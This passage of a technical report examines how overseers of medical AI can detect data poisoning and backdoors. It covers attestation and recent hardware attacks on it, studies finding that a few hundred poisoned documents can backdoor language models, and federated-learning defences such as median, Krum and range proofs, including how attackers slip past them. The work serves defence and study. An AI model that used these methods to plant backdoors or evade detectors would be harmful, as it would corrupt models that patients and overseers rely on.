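In Google's earlier system, phones did the training themselves and had to stay idle, charging and connected to WiFi until they finished. For a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point over 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed. Most of the others never received a task, and 6.5 million started but could not finish. With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

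Google also compared an English model from the new system with the one it was already using, on groups of 3.5 million phones. People typed equally fast with both and corrected the suggestions about equally often. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months. Its privacy budget, a measure of how much one phone's data can affect the result, was a third of the old model's. So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot has.

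Google still calls this arrangement federated learning, although it is very different from the one McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2016. The training data leaves the phone and sits in central storage, as in a data lake, but the company that stores it is not supposed to be able to read it. In 2024, Daly and some of the same colleagues redefined the term to depend on whether participants control their data and the programs that may use it. A hospital whose approval requires records to stay on its own computers could not use such a system. The custodian should therefore ask where the data goes before approving a "federated" project.

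### What an outside auditor can and cannot see

An auditor can read the programs that the access policies allow without owning a participating phone. They can also compile the published source code and check that the result matches the hashes in the policy. This improves on Google's earlier system, where an expert could, with much effort, inspect the software on a phone but not what ran on the company's servers. The auditor can now read the program to confirm how it limits what the model reveals about any one person.

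The auditor can't see the training data. If someone used thousands of phones to upload invented messages, the log would look the same as if the messages were real. The developer can also load parameters, and even a procedure for processing each user's data, while the program is running, without publishing either. Daly and colleagues argue that auditors can still verify the privacy guarantee, because the public program shows how it uses them. But auditors can't verify what the model learned from. An unpublished procedure could, for instance, discard every message in a certain dialect, and an auditor reading the public program couldn't tell.

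The differential privacy that protects users also weakens other audits, because its noise hides the traces that membership inference looks for.

Because the system can run any Python program, the three hospitals could use something like it to audit their own data. They could approve a second program that checks the encrypted records for duplicates or impossible lab values and publishes only the totals. But they would have to include that program in the policy before uploading any data. If an unforeseen problem emerged later, the restriction that prevents the operator from seeing the records would also apply to the overseer. After the keys expired, even an approved program could not read the data.

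### Weaknesses in the hardware

All this depends on the attestation being genuine. Google's system runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and Intel processors with TDX, and researchers broke the protections of both in 2025 and 2026.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that reads the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The same data at the same location always looks the same when encrypted, so they could recognise repeated values. From these they worked out the secret key that an Intel machine uses to prove it is genuine. Anyone with that key can sign a false attestation for a program that runs without protection. They also extracted secret keys from a protected area on AMD's newest servers.

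In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small device that stops new data from reaching memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. They used it to forge attestations on Intel's TDX.

These attacks require physical access to the server. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that SEV-SNP is not designed to resist them and that the company plans no fix. Another attack on AMD's technology needs only software. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), somebody who controls the host computer can interfere with the set-up of the protected area, then read or change its contents or forge its attestation. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports a further attack that exposes protected data.

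Even a genuine attestation may come from the wrong computer. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which a user checks a legitimate server but ends up sending data to a malicious one. None of the seven methods the team tested for linking the attestation to the connection prevented this. The flaw affects a system that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

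None of these works reports an attack on Gboard's training system. A stranger on the internet could not easily carry one out, but the operator of the machines is in a much better position to do so. Chuang and colleagues observe that such server hardware relies on the operator for physical security, although many people use it precisely because they don't want to trust the operator. Google's attestations are therefore good evidence that an ordinary employee could not read the uploads, but much weaker evidence that Google itself could not, since it presumably controls the buildings and the host software.

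Some users of this hardware now check that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept attestations only from particular processors they know to be in a safe place. The three hospitals could rent machines from a company with no interest in the sepsis model and give the overseer the right to inspect them. They would have to trust that company to guard the machines and keep their software up to date, but would not have to trust whoever was building the model.

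## Detecting poisoned data when the records can be inspected

Attestation can establish which program trained a model, but not whether the training records were true. An overseer who can inspect the records, in a central data lake or a trusted research environment (TRE), can at least look for false ones.

### Poisoning, error, bias and tampering

Suppose the three hospitals' sepsis model starts missing cases among patients over 80. One hospital's computer may have converted lab results to the wrong unit. Doctors may have under-recorded sepsis in older people, so that the model learned their bias. Somebody may have deliberately relabelled septic patients as healthy, which is data poisoning. Or the data may be fine, and somebody may have changed the model's parameters after training.

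An overseer often can't tell poisoning from error or bias by inspecting the records, because a malicious label and a careless one look the same. The overseer can find the bad labels but then has to ask who entered them and why. Tampering with the finished model is easier to recognise. If the operator has kept a manifest of the data, the code and the random settings, it can retrain the model. If the new model also misses the older patients, the fault lies in the data or the code. Otherwise, somebody probably altered the original model or trained it on something else.

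The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts poisoning that makes a model worse at everything with backdoors, which leave its ordinary performance intact. General damage is fairly easy to notice. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) cites an attack that poisoned 10% of the training data and made a model misclassify its target 99% of the time, which any routine test would reveal.

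Gu and colleagues' own backdoor was much harder to notice. They trained a model to read American traffic signs and to mistake a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed limit sign. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%, so a customer who tested the model before accepting it would have had no reason to complain. When they retrained a backdoored model to read Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. They also point out that a dishonest trainer could set the parameters by hand. A search of the training data would not reveal a backdoor made this way.

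### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poisoning attacks as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained on the standard amount of data for their size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make a model produce gibberish whenever it was given a trigger phrase.

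They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest's. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

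The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results undermine the idea that a dataset can be too big to poison, but 250 documents is not a universal threshold. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and did not check whether their backdoors would survive post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors did survive it, but more complicated ones may not. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers tried to plant backdoors in models that act as agents. After post-training, 250 poisoned documents had no measurable effect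 on models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

The threshold also depends on how the builder trains the model. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) taught models to answer somebody called Michael in German. In one setting, the behaviour disappeared when the number of poisoned examples fell from 500 to 400. The minimum of about 500 held when the model processed 128 examples at each training step. With 64 or fewer examples per step, the attack failed completely. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), models' sensitivity to random poisoning also changed during training. As a working assumption, an overseer should probably put the threshold in the hundreds of documents, without relying on an exact figure.

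### How many records an auditor must sample

A few hundred bad documents are very hard to find by spot checks. Suppose a language model's training set has 100 million documents, of which 250 are bad. A document picked at random has a 1 in 400,000 chance of being one of them. If an auditor picks $n$ documents, the chance of drawing at least one bad one is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{400{,}000}\right)^n,$$

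which reaches 95% when $n$ is about 1.2 million. At a minute per document, reading them would take 20,000 hours, or more than ten years of one person's work. An audit of 10,000 documents, which sounds thorough, would have a 2.5% chance of including a bad one.

The auditor must then recognise a poisoned document when they read it. If they spot only half of the poisoned documents they read, the required sample doubles to 2.4 million.

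Sampling is much more practical for smaller collections:

| Collection | Bad records | Sample for a 95% chance of drawing one |
|---|---|---|
| The three hospitals' 10,000 patient records | 250 | About 120 |
| A million medical images | 250 | About 12,000 |
| 100 million documents | 250 | About 1.2 million |

Staff at the three hospitals could compare 120 records with the patients' charts in a few days. But Souly and colleagues tested only language models, and their results don't show how many bad records it would take to corrupt a small sepsis predictor. If 25 were enough, the auditor would need to check about 1,100 records.

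### Screening a central store

The operator of a central data lake doesn't have to rely on samples, because software can examine every record. The operator can start with the sources. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, imagines 50 institutions that contribute 20,000 records each, with 250 bad records hidden in one institution's share. The bad records make up 0.025% of the whole collection but 1.25% of that share. An auditor who already suspected that institution could check about 240 of its records instead of 12,000 from the whole collection.

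Data from a reputable source can still be poisoned. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which most developers would trust.

Another approach is to look for records that resemble each other too closely. Planted records all have to train the model towards the same behaviour, so they may share a phrase or a combination of values that is rare elsewhere. Forty patient records with almost identical histories would deserve attention, although a copying error could also produce them.

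Outlier screening looks for records that don't fit with the rest. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, lists several versions. Clustering groups similar records and flags those that fit no group. Spectral signatures use a trained model's internal representations, where poisoned examples may stand out as a group even if they look normal to a reader.

Anomaly detection has performed poorly on text in at least one careful test. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on poisoned fine-tuning data, applying each to the instructions, the responses and the two together. Most combinations of detector and input found no poisoned examples. The best missed the majority and had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect detector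 scores 1.

*TraceGuard* (2026) gives two reasons why poisoned data is hard to detect. An attacker who knows which features a detector relies on can remove them. The operator also doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned, so it can't tell how many suspicious records to delete. The researchers propose searching for properties that an attack needs in order to work, because an attacker can't hide those without weakening the attack. This seems a better basis for a detector than features that happened to distinguish earlier attacks.

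Outlier screening can also remove honest data. A filter might well have removed the data from the smallest hospital in the Chinese sepsis study, where every patient had sepsis. Patients with rare diseases are outliers by definition. Flagged medical records should therefore be inspected rather than deleted automatically.

Content checks compare a record with something outside the dataset. A program can reject a body temperature of 60°C, and a hospital can check a suspicious lab result against the machine that produced it. A reader could easily spot the gibberish text that Souly and colleagues planted, but it takes an expert to recognise a plausible false statement about a drug. Souly and colleagues also cite a poisoning method in which the prompt that triggers the behaviour never appears in the training data, so even a complete search for that prompt would fail.

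Screening can help even if it misses some poisoned documents. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a filter that removed 150 of the 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. An attacker who expected such a filter could plant more, if they had enough access. Anthropic, the AI company where some of the team work, thinks that access is usually the attacker's main difficulty. It also describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data. The defender has to preserve the data to keep this advantage. An operator who has kept January's version of the data lake can screen it again if someone invents a better detector in June.

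### Retraining without the suspect data

When the operator suspects a source, it can retrain the model without that source's data. For the sepsis model, it could train one version on all the records and three more that each leave out one hospital. If the model stops missing patients over 80 only when the second hospital's records are left out, those records are the likely cause. The test detects poisoning, error and bias equally well, so it can't show that anyone intended harm.

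Comparing versions of the model is much less useful for finding a backdoor, because they will differ noticeably only when somebody enters the trigger, and an overseer usually doesn't know what that is. A guess would have to be precise. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled their triggers, the models mostly behaved normally.

Retraining a large language model from scratch is very expensive, so a builder may prefer to continue training the existing model on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that this slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and that the speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training. The traffic-sign backdoor also survived retraining, so further training on clean data is a poor substitute for starting again.

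Training a small model on the suspect data alone to see whether it misbehaves can also miss poisoning. In *Homeopathic Learning*, 5,000 poisoned examples on their own produced the hidden behaviour 0% of the time, even after more than 8,000 training steps. In another run, 2,500 poisoned examples mixed with 97,500 clean ones produced it 92% of the time. An operator who tested the suspect batch by itself could therefore declare it harmless and return it to the mixture, where it could produce the hidden behaviour.

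### Medical misinformation in web data

An attacker who wants to spread falsehoods does not need a trigger. In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a dataset widely used to train language models, by adding medical misinformation written by AI. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models.

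Poisoning 0.001% of the training tokens takes more planted text than the gibberish experiments did. In the largest dataset that Souly and colleagues used, it would take 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 documents of the length they planted. But misinformation can affect anyone who asks about the topic, while a backdoor takes effect only when its trigger appears.

It is unclear whether the near-constant number applies to misinformation, because researchers have tended to vary the percentage. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested text planted in public discussions to favour one of two rival names. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the smallest model preferred the favoured name 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% without poisoning. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest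 kept less than 15%, so larger models were more resistant in this experiment.

Alber and colleagues also built a screening method that checks a model's output rather than its training data. It compares medical statements in the output with a knowledge graph, a network of accepted facts such as which drug treats which disease. It runs on ordinary computers and works with any model. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) gives its F1 score as 85.7%. Together these figures imply that about 80% of its flags were correct. In everyday use, where harmful answers should be rarer than in the test, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

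The method could protect patients even when nobody can inspect the training data. However, an overseer can't use it to determine whether poisoning caused a false statement, since language models also produce false statements without being poisoned. It is also only as reliable as the knowledge graph. The builders of such graphs draw on the medical literature, so Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, investigate whether somebody could corrupt the graphs by using AI to write false research.

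### Poisoned records in a trusted research environment

The operator of a trusted research environment can screen records in the same ways as the operator of a data lake. It also prepares the extract for each project, so if a researcher relabels patients inside the workspace, an auditor can compare the altered file with the original. This makes poisoning inside the platform relatively easy to prove.

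The operator has far less evidence about what happened before the records arrived. Abtahi identifies hospital insiders as the most realistic threat, because technicians, laboratory staff and data analysts can add or change records as part of their jobs. The TRE would receive the false entries through the proper channel, copy them exactly and hash the copy.

In another of Abtahi's scenarios, a group of people attends real appointments and describes invented symptoms, which AI note-taking software records. An auditor who compared the training data with the hospital's own charts would find that they matched. Abtahi stresses that the scenario is hypothetical and has no known precedent.

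De-identification makes such entries harder to investigate. An analyst who noticed forty strangely similar histories would want to know whether the patients shared an address or whether one member of staff had typed them all. The extract normally omits addresses and may omit staff names too. If each project has its own patient numbers, as at UK Biobank, two teams can't easily tell whether they have found the same suspicious records.

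The custodian can reduce this problem by replacing each staff member's name with a code, so that analysts can see that one person made all the entries without knowing who it was. It could also keep the key that links records to patients and ask the hospital to check a particular group, without revealing the patients' identities to the researchers.

Output checks offer little protection against poisoning because they test for leaks, so a backdoored sepsis model that leaks nothing about patients would pass. Abtahi lists differential privacy among the defences against poisoning, but it protects less well against hundreds of records planted for the same purpose than against one.

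Before release, a TRE could add a separate test for poisoning. Abtahi suggests running several different models side by side, including older versions, and investigating when they start to disagree about a particular group of patients. Some disagreement is normal, since expert radiologists differ on about 3–5% of cases. This is a sensible way to catch a model that has begun to fail older patients, but a backdoor would cause no disagreement until its trigger appeared. Nobody has tested the method for detecting poisoning, and Abtahi labels it "unvalidated".

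### Which figures for health care are measured?

Abtahi's article, which draws on 41 security studies, reports that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI, that success rates are typically 60% or more, and that detection takes 6 to 12 months. These figures are not all based on the same kind of evidence.

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100–500 poisoned samples | Laboratory experiments, many on general text and images |
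| Success rates of 60% or more | The same kind of experiments |
| 6–12 months to detect, sometimes years | Expert judgement |
| 50–200 institutions affected by one poisoned supplier | A hypothetical scenario |

The sample sizes come from experiments, but mostly not ones done in hospitals. Abtahi's article gives a range of 100 to 500 images for radiology and pathology models and cites a later version of *BadNets*, but the original experiments by Gu and colleagues used handwritten digits and traffic signs. Abtahi also relies on Souly and colleagues for the claim that the size of the dataset doesn't matter, although they studied language models and not medical images. It is reasonable to suspect that medical models are similarly vulnerable, but the numbers could be quite different.

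Nobody has measured the detection times. Abtahi's abstract calls them estimates, and the article explains that they come from expert judgement informed by the laboratory studies, but a later summary in the same article lists them among its "empirical findings". An earlier preprint, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), states in a footnote on one scenario that there was "no direct measurement available". The article documents no real attacks on hospital models. A reliable average would require a collection of such attacks, and even that would omit any that nobody had discovered.

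### Does privacy law shield attackers?

The preprint argued that American and European privacy laws might shield attackers from detection. To find a group of fake patients, a hospital would have to compare many people's records. The preprint claimed that the law prohibits this without consent or a legal cause, and that the hospital could establish a cause only by making the comparison.

The journal version makes a weaker claim. It still describes a paradox, but now says that the laws "restrict" such analysis, and it cites provisions in both American and European rules that allow processing for health care operations or legitimate security interests. It concludes that hospitals face "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". Hospitals would need a formal monitoring programme and a documented reason for it. Abtahi adds that most institutions avoid large-scale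 searches for anomalies in identifiable records because they worry about breaking the rules.

The weaker claim is more convincing. An operator can search de-identified records for suspiciously similar histories and needs names only if it finds some. Abtahi's strongest legal argument about Europe is that automated analysis requires explicit consent when it significantly affects a person. Turning a patient away because software found their visits suspicious would clearly count as a significant effect. Leaving the patient's record out of a training set does not change their care, so it should be much easier to justify.

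Privacy rules can still help an attacker if they prevent hospitals from seeing each other's records. Suppose forty fake patients spread their visits over twenty hospitals. Each hospital would see two unremarkable people, and only someone who could compare records from all twenty could notice the pattern. The operator of a data lake or a TRE that holds those records could make the comparison, if its approvals allow it.

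## Detecting poisoned contributions in federated learning

When hospitals train a model with federated learning, nobody outside a hospital can compare its patients with another hospital's. The coordinator receives only model updates, so it has to look for poisoning in those. With secure aggregation, it can see only the combined update, not each hospital's.

### Poisoned records and false updates

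Suppose a staff member at one hospital relabels septic patients as healthy. The hospital doesn't notice, trains as agreed, and sends in an update that teaches the shared model to miss sepsis. A dishonest hospital could instead make up an update without training. A made-up update can be any size, so it can do more damage than training on the relabelled records would allow. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, cite research in which a single participant planted a backdoor in one round by sending an update that effectively replaced the shared model.

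Some defences work against only one of these problems:

| Defence | Honest training on poisoned records | Made-up update |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the hospital's records | Can find the bad records | Finds nothing wrong |
| Proving that the hospital trained as agreed, as in OPFL | Accepts the update | Rejects it, if the audit covers that round |
| Limiting the size of updates | Rejects it only if it is too large | Rejects it only if it is too large |
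| Robust aggregation | Limits its effect if it differs from the others | Limits its effect if it differs from the others |

Su and colleagues, who designed OPFL, suggest adding robust aggregation to deal with poisoned records. But an overseer can't tell from an unusual update whether the hospital that sent it was deceived or is dishonest. A deceived hospital has good reason to help trace the bad records, while a dishonest one may destroy the evidence.

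### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few strange updates can't move far. Suppose five hospitals of equal size send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −9 for one parameter. The average is −0.96, so a single hospital has reversed the direction in which the other four wanted to move the model. Three common rules avoid this:

- The median puts the updates in order and takes the middle one, 1.0. It does this separately for every parameter.
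- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, here 1.2 and −9, and averages the rest. The result is again 1.0.
- Krum compares whole updates. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps the single update with the lowest total. With five hospitals and one expected attacker, it counts two neighbours. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie with a score of 0.02, while −9 scores about 198.

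The median keeps each parameter within the range of the honest values as long as most hospitals are honest. The trimmed mean also requires a good estimate of the number of attackers. If a second hospital sent −9 instead of 1.2 and the coordinator still dropped only one value from each end, the trimmed mean would be about −2.4, while the median would be 0.9. Krum needs at least $2f+3$ participants to withstand $f$ attackers, which means five hospitals for one attacker and seven for two. It also discards most of the honest updates in each round because it keeps only one.

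A careful attacker would send an update that looks normal, such as 0.95, rather than −9. The median of the four honest updates is 1.05, and adding either value lowers it to 1.0. The attack A Little Is Enough works on this principle, shifting every parameter slightly, within the ordinary variation between honest participants.

Robust aggregation therefore limits the damage without necessarily identifying the attacker. *PoCQ* (2026), which proposes a detection system, points out that robust aggregation rules don't judge a participant's behaviour over several rounds or exclude anyone. The coordinator could count how often each hospital is the outlier, but a hospital may be an outlier often for an innocent reason.

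### When the outlier is honest

A children's hospital might, in good faith, send −2 in place of the −9. Young children normally have faster heartbeats and breathing than adults, so a reading that suggests sepsis in an adult may be healthy in a toddler. The average of the five updates would then be 0.44, but the median and the trimmed mean would still be 1.0, and Krum would still pick 1.0 or 1.1. The rules that protected the model from sabotage would have discarded the only data on children. The finished model may be unsafe for them, although the coordinator would have recorded a successful defence.

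In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) looked for this effect in real hospital data. (Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or a fault.) Most earlier tests of robust aggregation used 20 to 100 simulated participants, but real health projects are much smaller. The seven datasets in FLamby, a standard collection for testing federated learning in health care, each involve two to six institutions. Malkani used three of these datasets, covering heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer in six regions and skin images from six centres.

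In all three datasets, the rules that treat hospitals equally gave less weight to whichever institution's updates were most unusual. In the heart data, this was the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 training patients. In the other two datasets, the rules tended to give less weight to larger institutions, so the problem doesn't only affect small or specialised hospitals.

The aggregation rule Krum can't protect a group of four hospitals against even one attacker. The trimmed mean becomes the median in a group this small, because dropping the highest and lowest of four values leaves the middle two, whose average is the median. If two of the four hospitals are malicious, none of the robust rules Malkani examined is valid.

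Differences in hospital size cause a further difficulty. In the three-hospital sepsis project, the updates for one parameter were −0.3, −0.1 and +0.4, and the average weighted by records was +0.18. The median is −0.1, so using it would move the parameter the other way and give the hospital with 6,000 of the 10,000 records almost no influence. A weighted median counts each hospital's value once for every record it holds, so the result is the largest hospital's +0.4, whatever the others send. Malkani calls this a dictatorship, and it occurs whenever one participant has more than half the data. If that participant is the attacker, the weighted median offers no protection. One centre in the skin dataset had 53.4% of the data, and the largest hospital in the Chinese sepsis study had 82%.

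Robust aggregation is a poor fit for the three sepsis hospitals. It can discount most of the patients' data or let one hospital determine the result, and it can't distinguish an unusual population from an attack. An overseer would do better to treat an outlying update as a reason to inspect the records of the hospital that sent it.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

The coordinator has to see each update to sort them or measure the distances between them, but secure aggregation shows it only their sum. In the example with the −9, the sum is −4.8 and the median is 1.0. Five hospitals that all sent −0.96 would produce the same sum, but their median would be −0.96. The coordinator therefore cannot calculate the median from the sum alone.

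*CQSA* (2026) calls robust rules incompatible with secure aggregation for this reason. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) describes it only as unclear whether robust rules can work with existing methods, which mainly do addition. Other designs do run a robust rule on hidden updates. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) list systems that calculate a version of Krum by secure multi-party computation, and one that relies on protected hardware. The cryptographic versions need a lot of computation because comparing two encrypted numbers takes far more of it than adding them.

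### Sums over small groups

A compromise that takes less computation is to reveal sums over small groups. Suppose nine hospitals are arranged in a grid of three rows and three columns, and the coordinator learns the total for each row and each column. Eight hospitals send 1 and one sends −9. The row and column containing the bad hospital each total −7, while the other four totals are 3, so the coordinator can identify the bad hospital as the one where the two −7 groups cross. With two attackers in different rows and columns, four hospitals are suspects, and two of them are innocent.

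*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* describes FedGT, a system that uses this idea, known as group testing, to identify malicious participants under secure aggregation. Group testing reduces privacy somewhat, because each total now combines updates from three hospitals instead of nine. A coordinator that expects honest updates of about 1 can also make a good guess at the update that distorted a total.

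The coordinator can instead take the median of the group averages, which limits an attacker's effect without identifying the attacker. Malkani notes that this requires more than twice as many groups as attackers. Four hospitals in pairs make two groups, which is too few to withstand even one attacker. Six hospitals in pairs make three groups, which is enough to withstand one attacker but not two.

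Another approach uses the total from each round to judge participants over time. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) gives each participant a reputation score, penalises attacks and uses the scores to choose who trains in later rounds. In a test with one attacker and 11 honest participants, the attacker's score stayed at about 0.05 and the honest participants scored at least 0.85. This approach seems to suit large groups where different participants train in each round. If the same three hospitals take part every time, a bad total gives no reason to suspect one more than the others.

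### Range proofs

Several protocols, including *Armadillo* (2025), combine secure aggregation with checks on what participants send. One such check is a range proof, which lets a hospital show that a hidden number lies between two limits without revealing the number. If the limits were −2 and 2, a hospital that sent −9 could not produce a valid proof, and the coordinator would refuse its update.

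The children's hospital could prove that its −2 was within the limits, so its patients' data would still influence the model. But a saboteur could also send −2 and pull the average from 1.05 to 0.44. Range proofs are therefore better than the median at including unusual hospitals but worse at protecting the model. Tighter limits would block more attacks but also exclude more honest outliers. Su and colleagues point out that such checks establish a property of the update, not how the hospital produced it.

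### Proving that the coordinator excluded the right updates

Robust aggregation gives the coordinator a new power, because it can drop a hospital's update and blame the rule. Lesaignoux and colleagues published a protocol in September 2026 that lets anyone check whether it followed the rule. In each round:

1. Every hospital scales its update to a standard length and records the original length separately. It publishes a commitment to each number, which hides the number but prevents the hospital from changing it later.
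2. The hospital sends the actual numbers to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator adds up the scaled updates and measures how closely each one points in the same direction as the total. The measure, called cosine similarity, runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite one.
4. It leaves out every update below a published threshold and averages the rest at their original lengths.
5. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it did all this correctly, using every valid update that arrived before the deadline.

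An auditor can check the proofs without seeing any updates, but the coordinator sees them all. The protocol therefore doesn't resolve the conflict with secure aggregation, which Lesaignoux and colleagues left outside their scope. They assume that at most half the participants are malicious, that nobody can delete anything from the public record, and that each participant submits only one update per round. An optional proof prevents a coordinator and a hospital from colluding to submit a wrongly scaled update.

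The prototype produced and checked proofs within minutes, at the cost of hundreds of megabytes of storage. For larger models, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimated the times for one round:

| Parameters | Participants | Producing the proofs | Checking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 84 seconds |
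| 1 million | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

Producing the proofs for fifty training rounds with a million parameters and 100 participants would take about two hours, which is acceptable for a model that takes months to plan. But the medical imaging model that Raggio and colleagues tested has about 27 million parameters, far more than the largest model size in the estimates.

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter on handwriting, tweets and artificial data, with at least 20 participants, of whom 10% to 40% were malicious. Across six kinds of attack, its accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than that of ordinary averaging without an attack. The median lost 2.8 points and Krum lost 4.1. The team's earlier filter, which is impractical to prove, lost only 1.8. Because the new protocol is barely more accurate than the median, its advantage is that outsiders can check it.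 The tests included no backdoor attacks or medical data.

The proofs also hide which updates the coordinator excluded, and how many, so that attackers can't learn how to stay just above the threshold. This secrecy would be a problem in a hospital project. The rule would exclude the children's hospital's update of −2 because it points in the opposite direction to the total, and the hospital would never find out. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention that revealing the exclusions would simplify the proofs. Hospitals should probably choose to reveal them, or at least have the coordinator report them to an overseer, who could then investigate whether the excluded hospital has bad data or different patients.

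### Experiments on medical data

Raggio and colleagues studied a model that turns brain MRI scans into artificial CT scans, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy. Four hospitals with 79 patients in total trained the model, and a fifth, with 23 patients, only tested it. The researchers poisoned one training hospital at a time by mixing random noise into its scans. The table gives the average error in Hounsfield units (the scale for CT brightness) at the fifth hospital when they poisoned the largest contributor.

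| Noise in the poisoned scans | Error with averaging | Error with the median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 109 |
| 10% | 121 | 109 |
| 50% | 207 | 114 |
| 100% | 787 | 131 |

The median worked well against heavy noise, although some damage remained at 100%. Its advantage was less reliable against 10% noise. When the researchers poisoned the smallest training hospital this lightly, the error at the fifth hospital was 104 with averaging and 108 with the median. They suggest that light noise may look like the ordinary differences between hospitals' scanners. Such noise could still matter to patients, because a small, consistent error in brightness can affect the calculated radiation dose without visibly changing the image.

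Raggio and colleagues also showed that secure aggregation greatly weakened a membership inference attack on individual updates. They describe secure aggregation and the median as complementary defences, but they tested the two separately. An ordinary median is calculated from the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides, so a hospital group couldn't simply use both together.

Malkani's experiments help separate the damage done by an attack from the loss of a hospital's honest data. Each institution, and then every possible pair, acted as the attacker, and Malkani repeated the training without the attackers. When the largest skin centre attacked, the loss of its honest data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points under aggregation rules that count hospitals equally, and the attack itself lowered it by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points. Under the weighted median and similar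 rules, the attack lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points. An overseer should therefore ask how well the model would have done without the attacking hospital before concluding that a defence has failed.

*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026) mostly examines attacks on models that have already been trained. Five participants trained models that link medical images to text. In the main experiments, the researchers slightly altered the images given to the finished models, and both defences they tested also operate at that stage. The high success rates in these experiments therefore don't measure how easily a hospital can poison the training.

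One short section tests a backdoor planted during training, but it doesn't report how many of the five participants were malicious and includes no defence against poisoning. With ordinary averaging, the trigger worked on 71% to 100% of images, depending on the dataset. But accuracy on normal images also fell sharply, from 90% to 33% in the organ scans, so a routine test would have exposed the problem. A model that gave the attacker's chosen answer for every image would also score 100% for the trigger.

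A more worrying result came from FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that keeps each participant's model close to the shared one. In the mildest setting, its accuracy on images of kidney cells was 46% without the backdoor and 45% with it, but the trigger worked 99.8% of the time. A hospital that checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed the backdoor.

The closest comparison for a backdoor test with a defence comes from outside medicine. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) used four participants. The backdoor worked 94.9% of the time with averaging, 49.8% with the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4% with Krum. Krum did well even though its guarantee doesn't cover a group of four. In another test, two of the four participants attacked together, and the median and trimmed mean did no better than averaging.

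### Is a poisoned hospital easier to find in pooled data?

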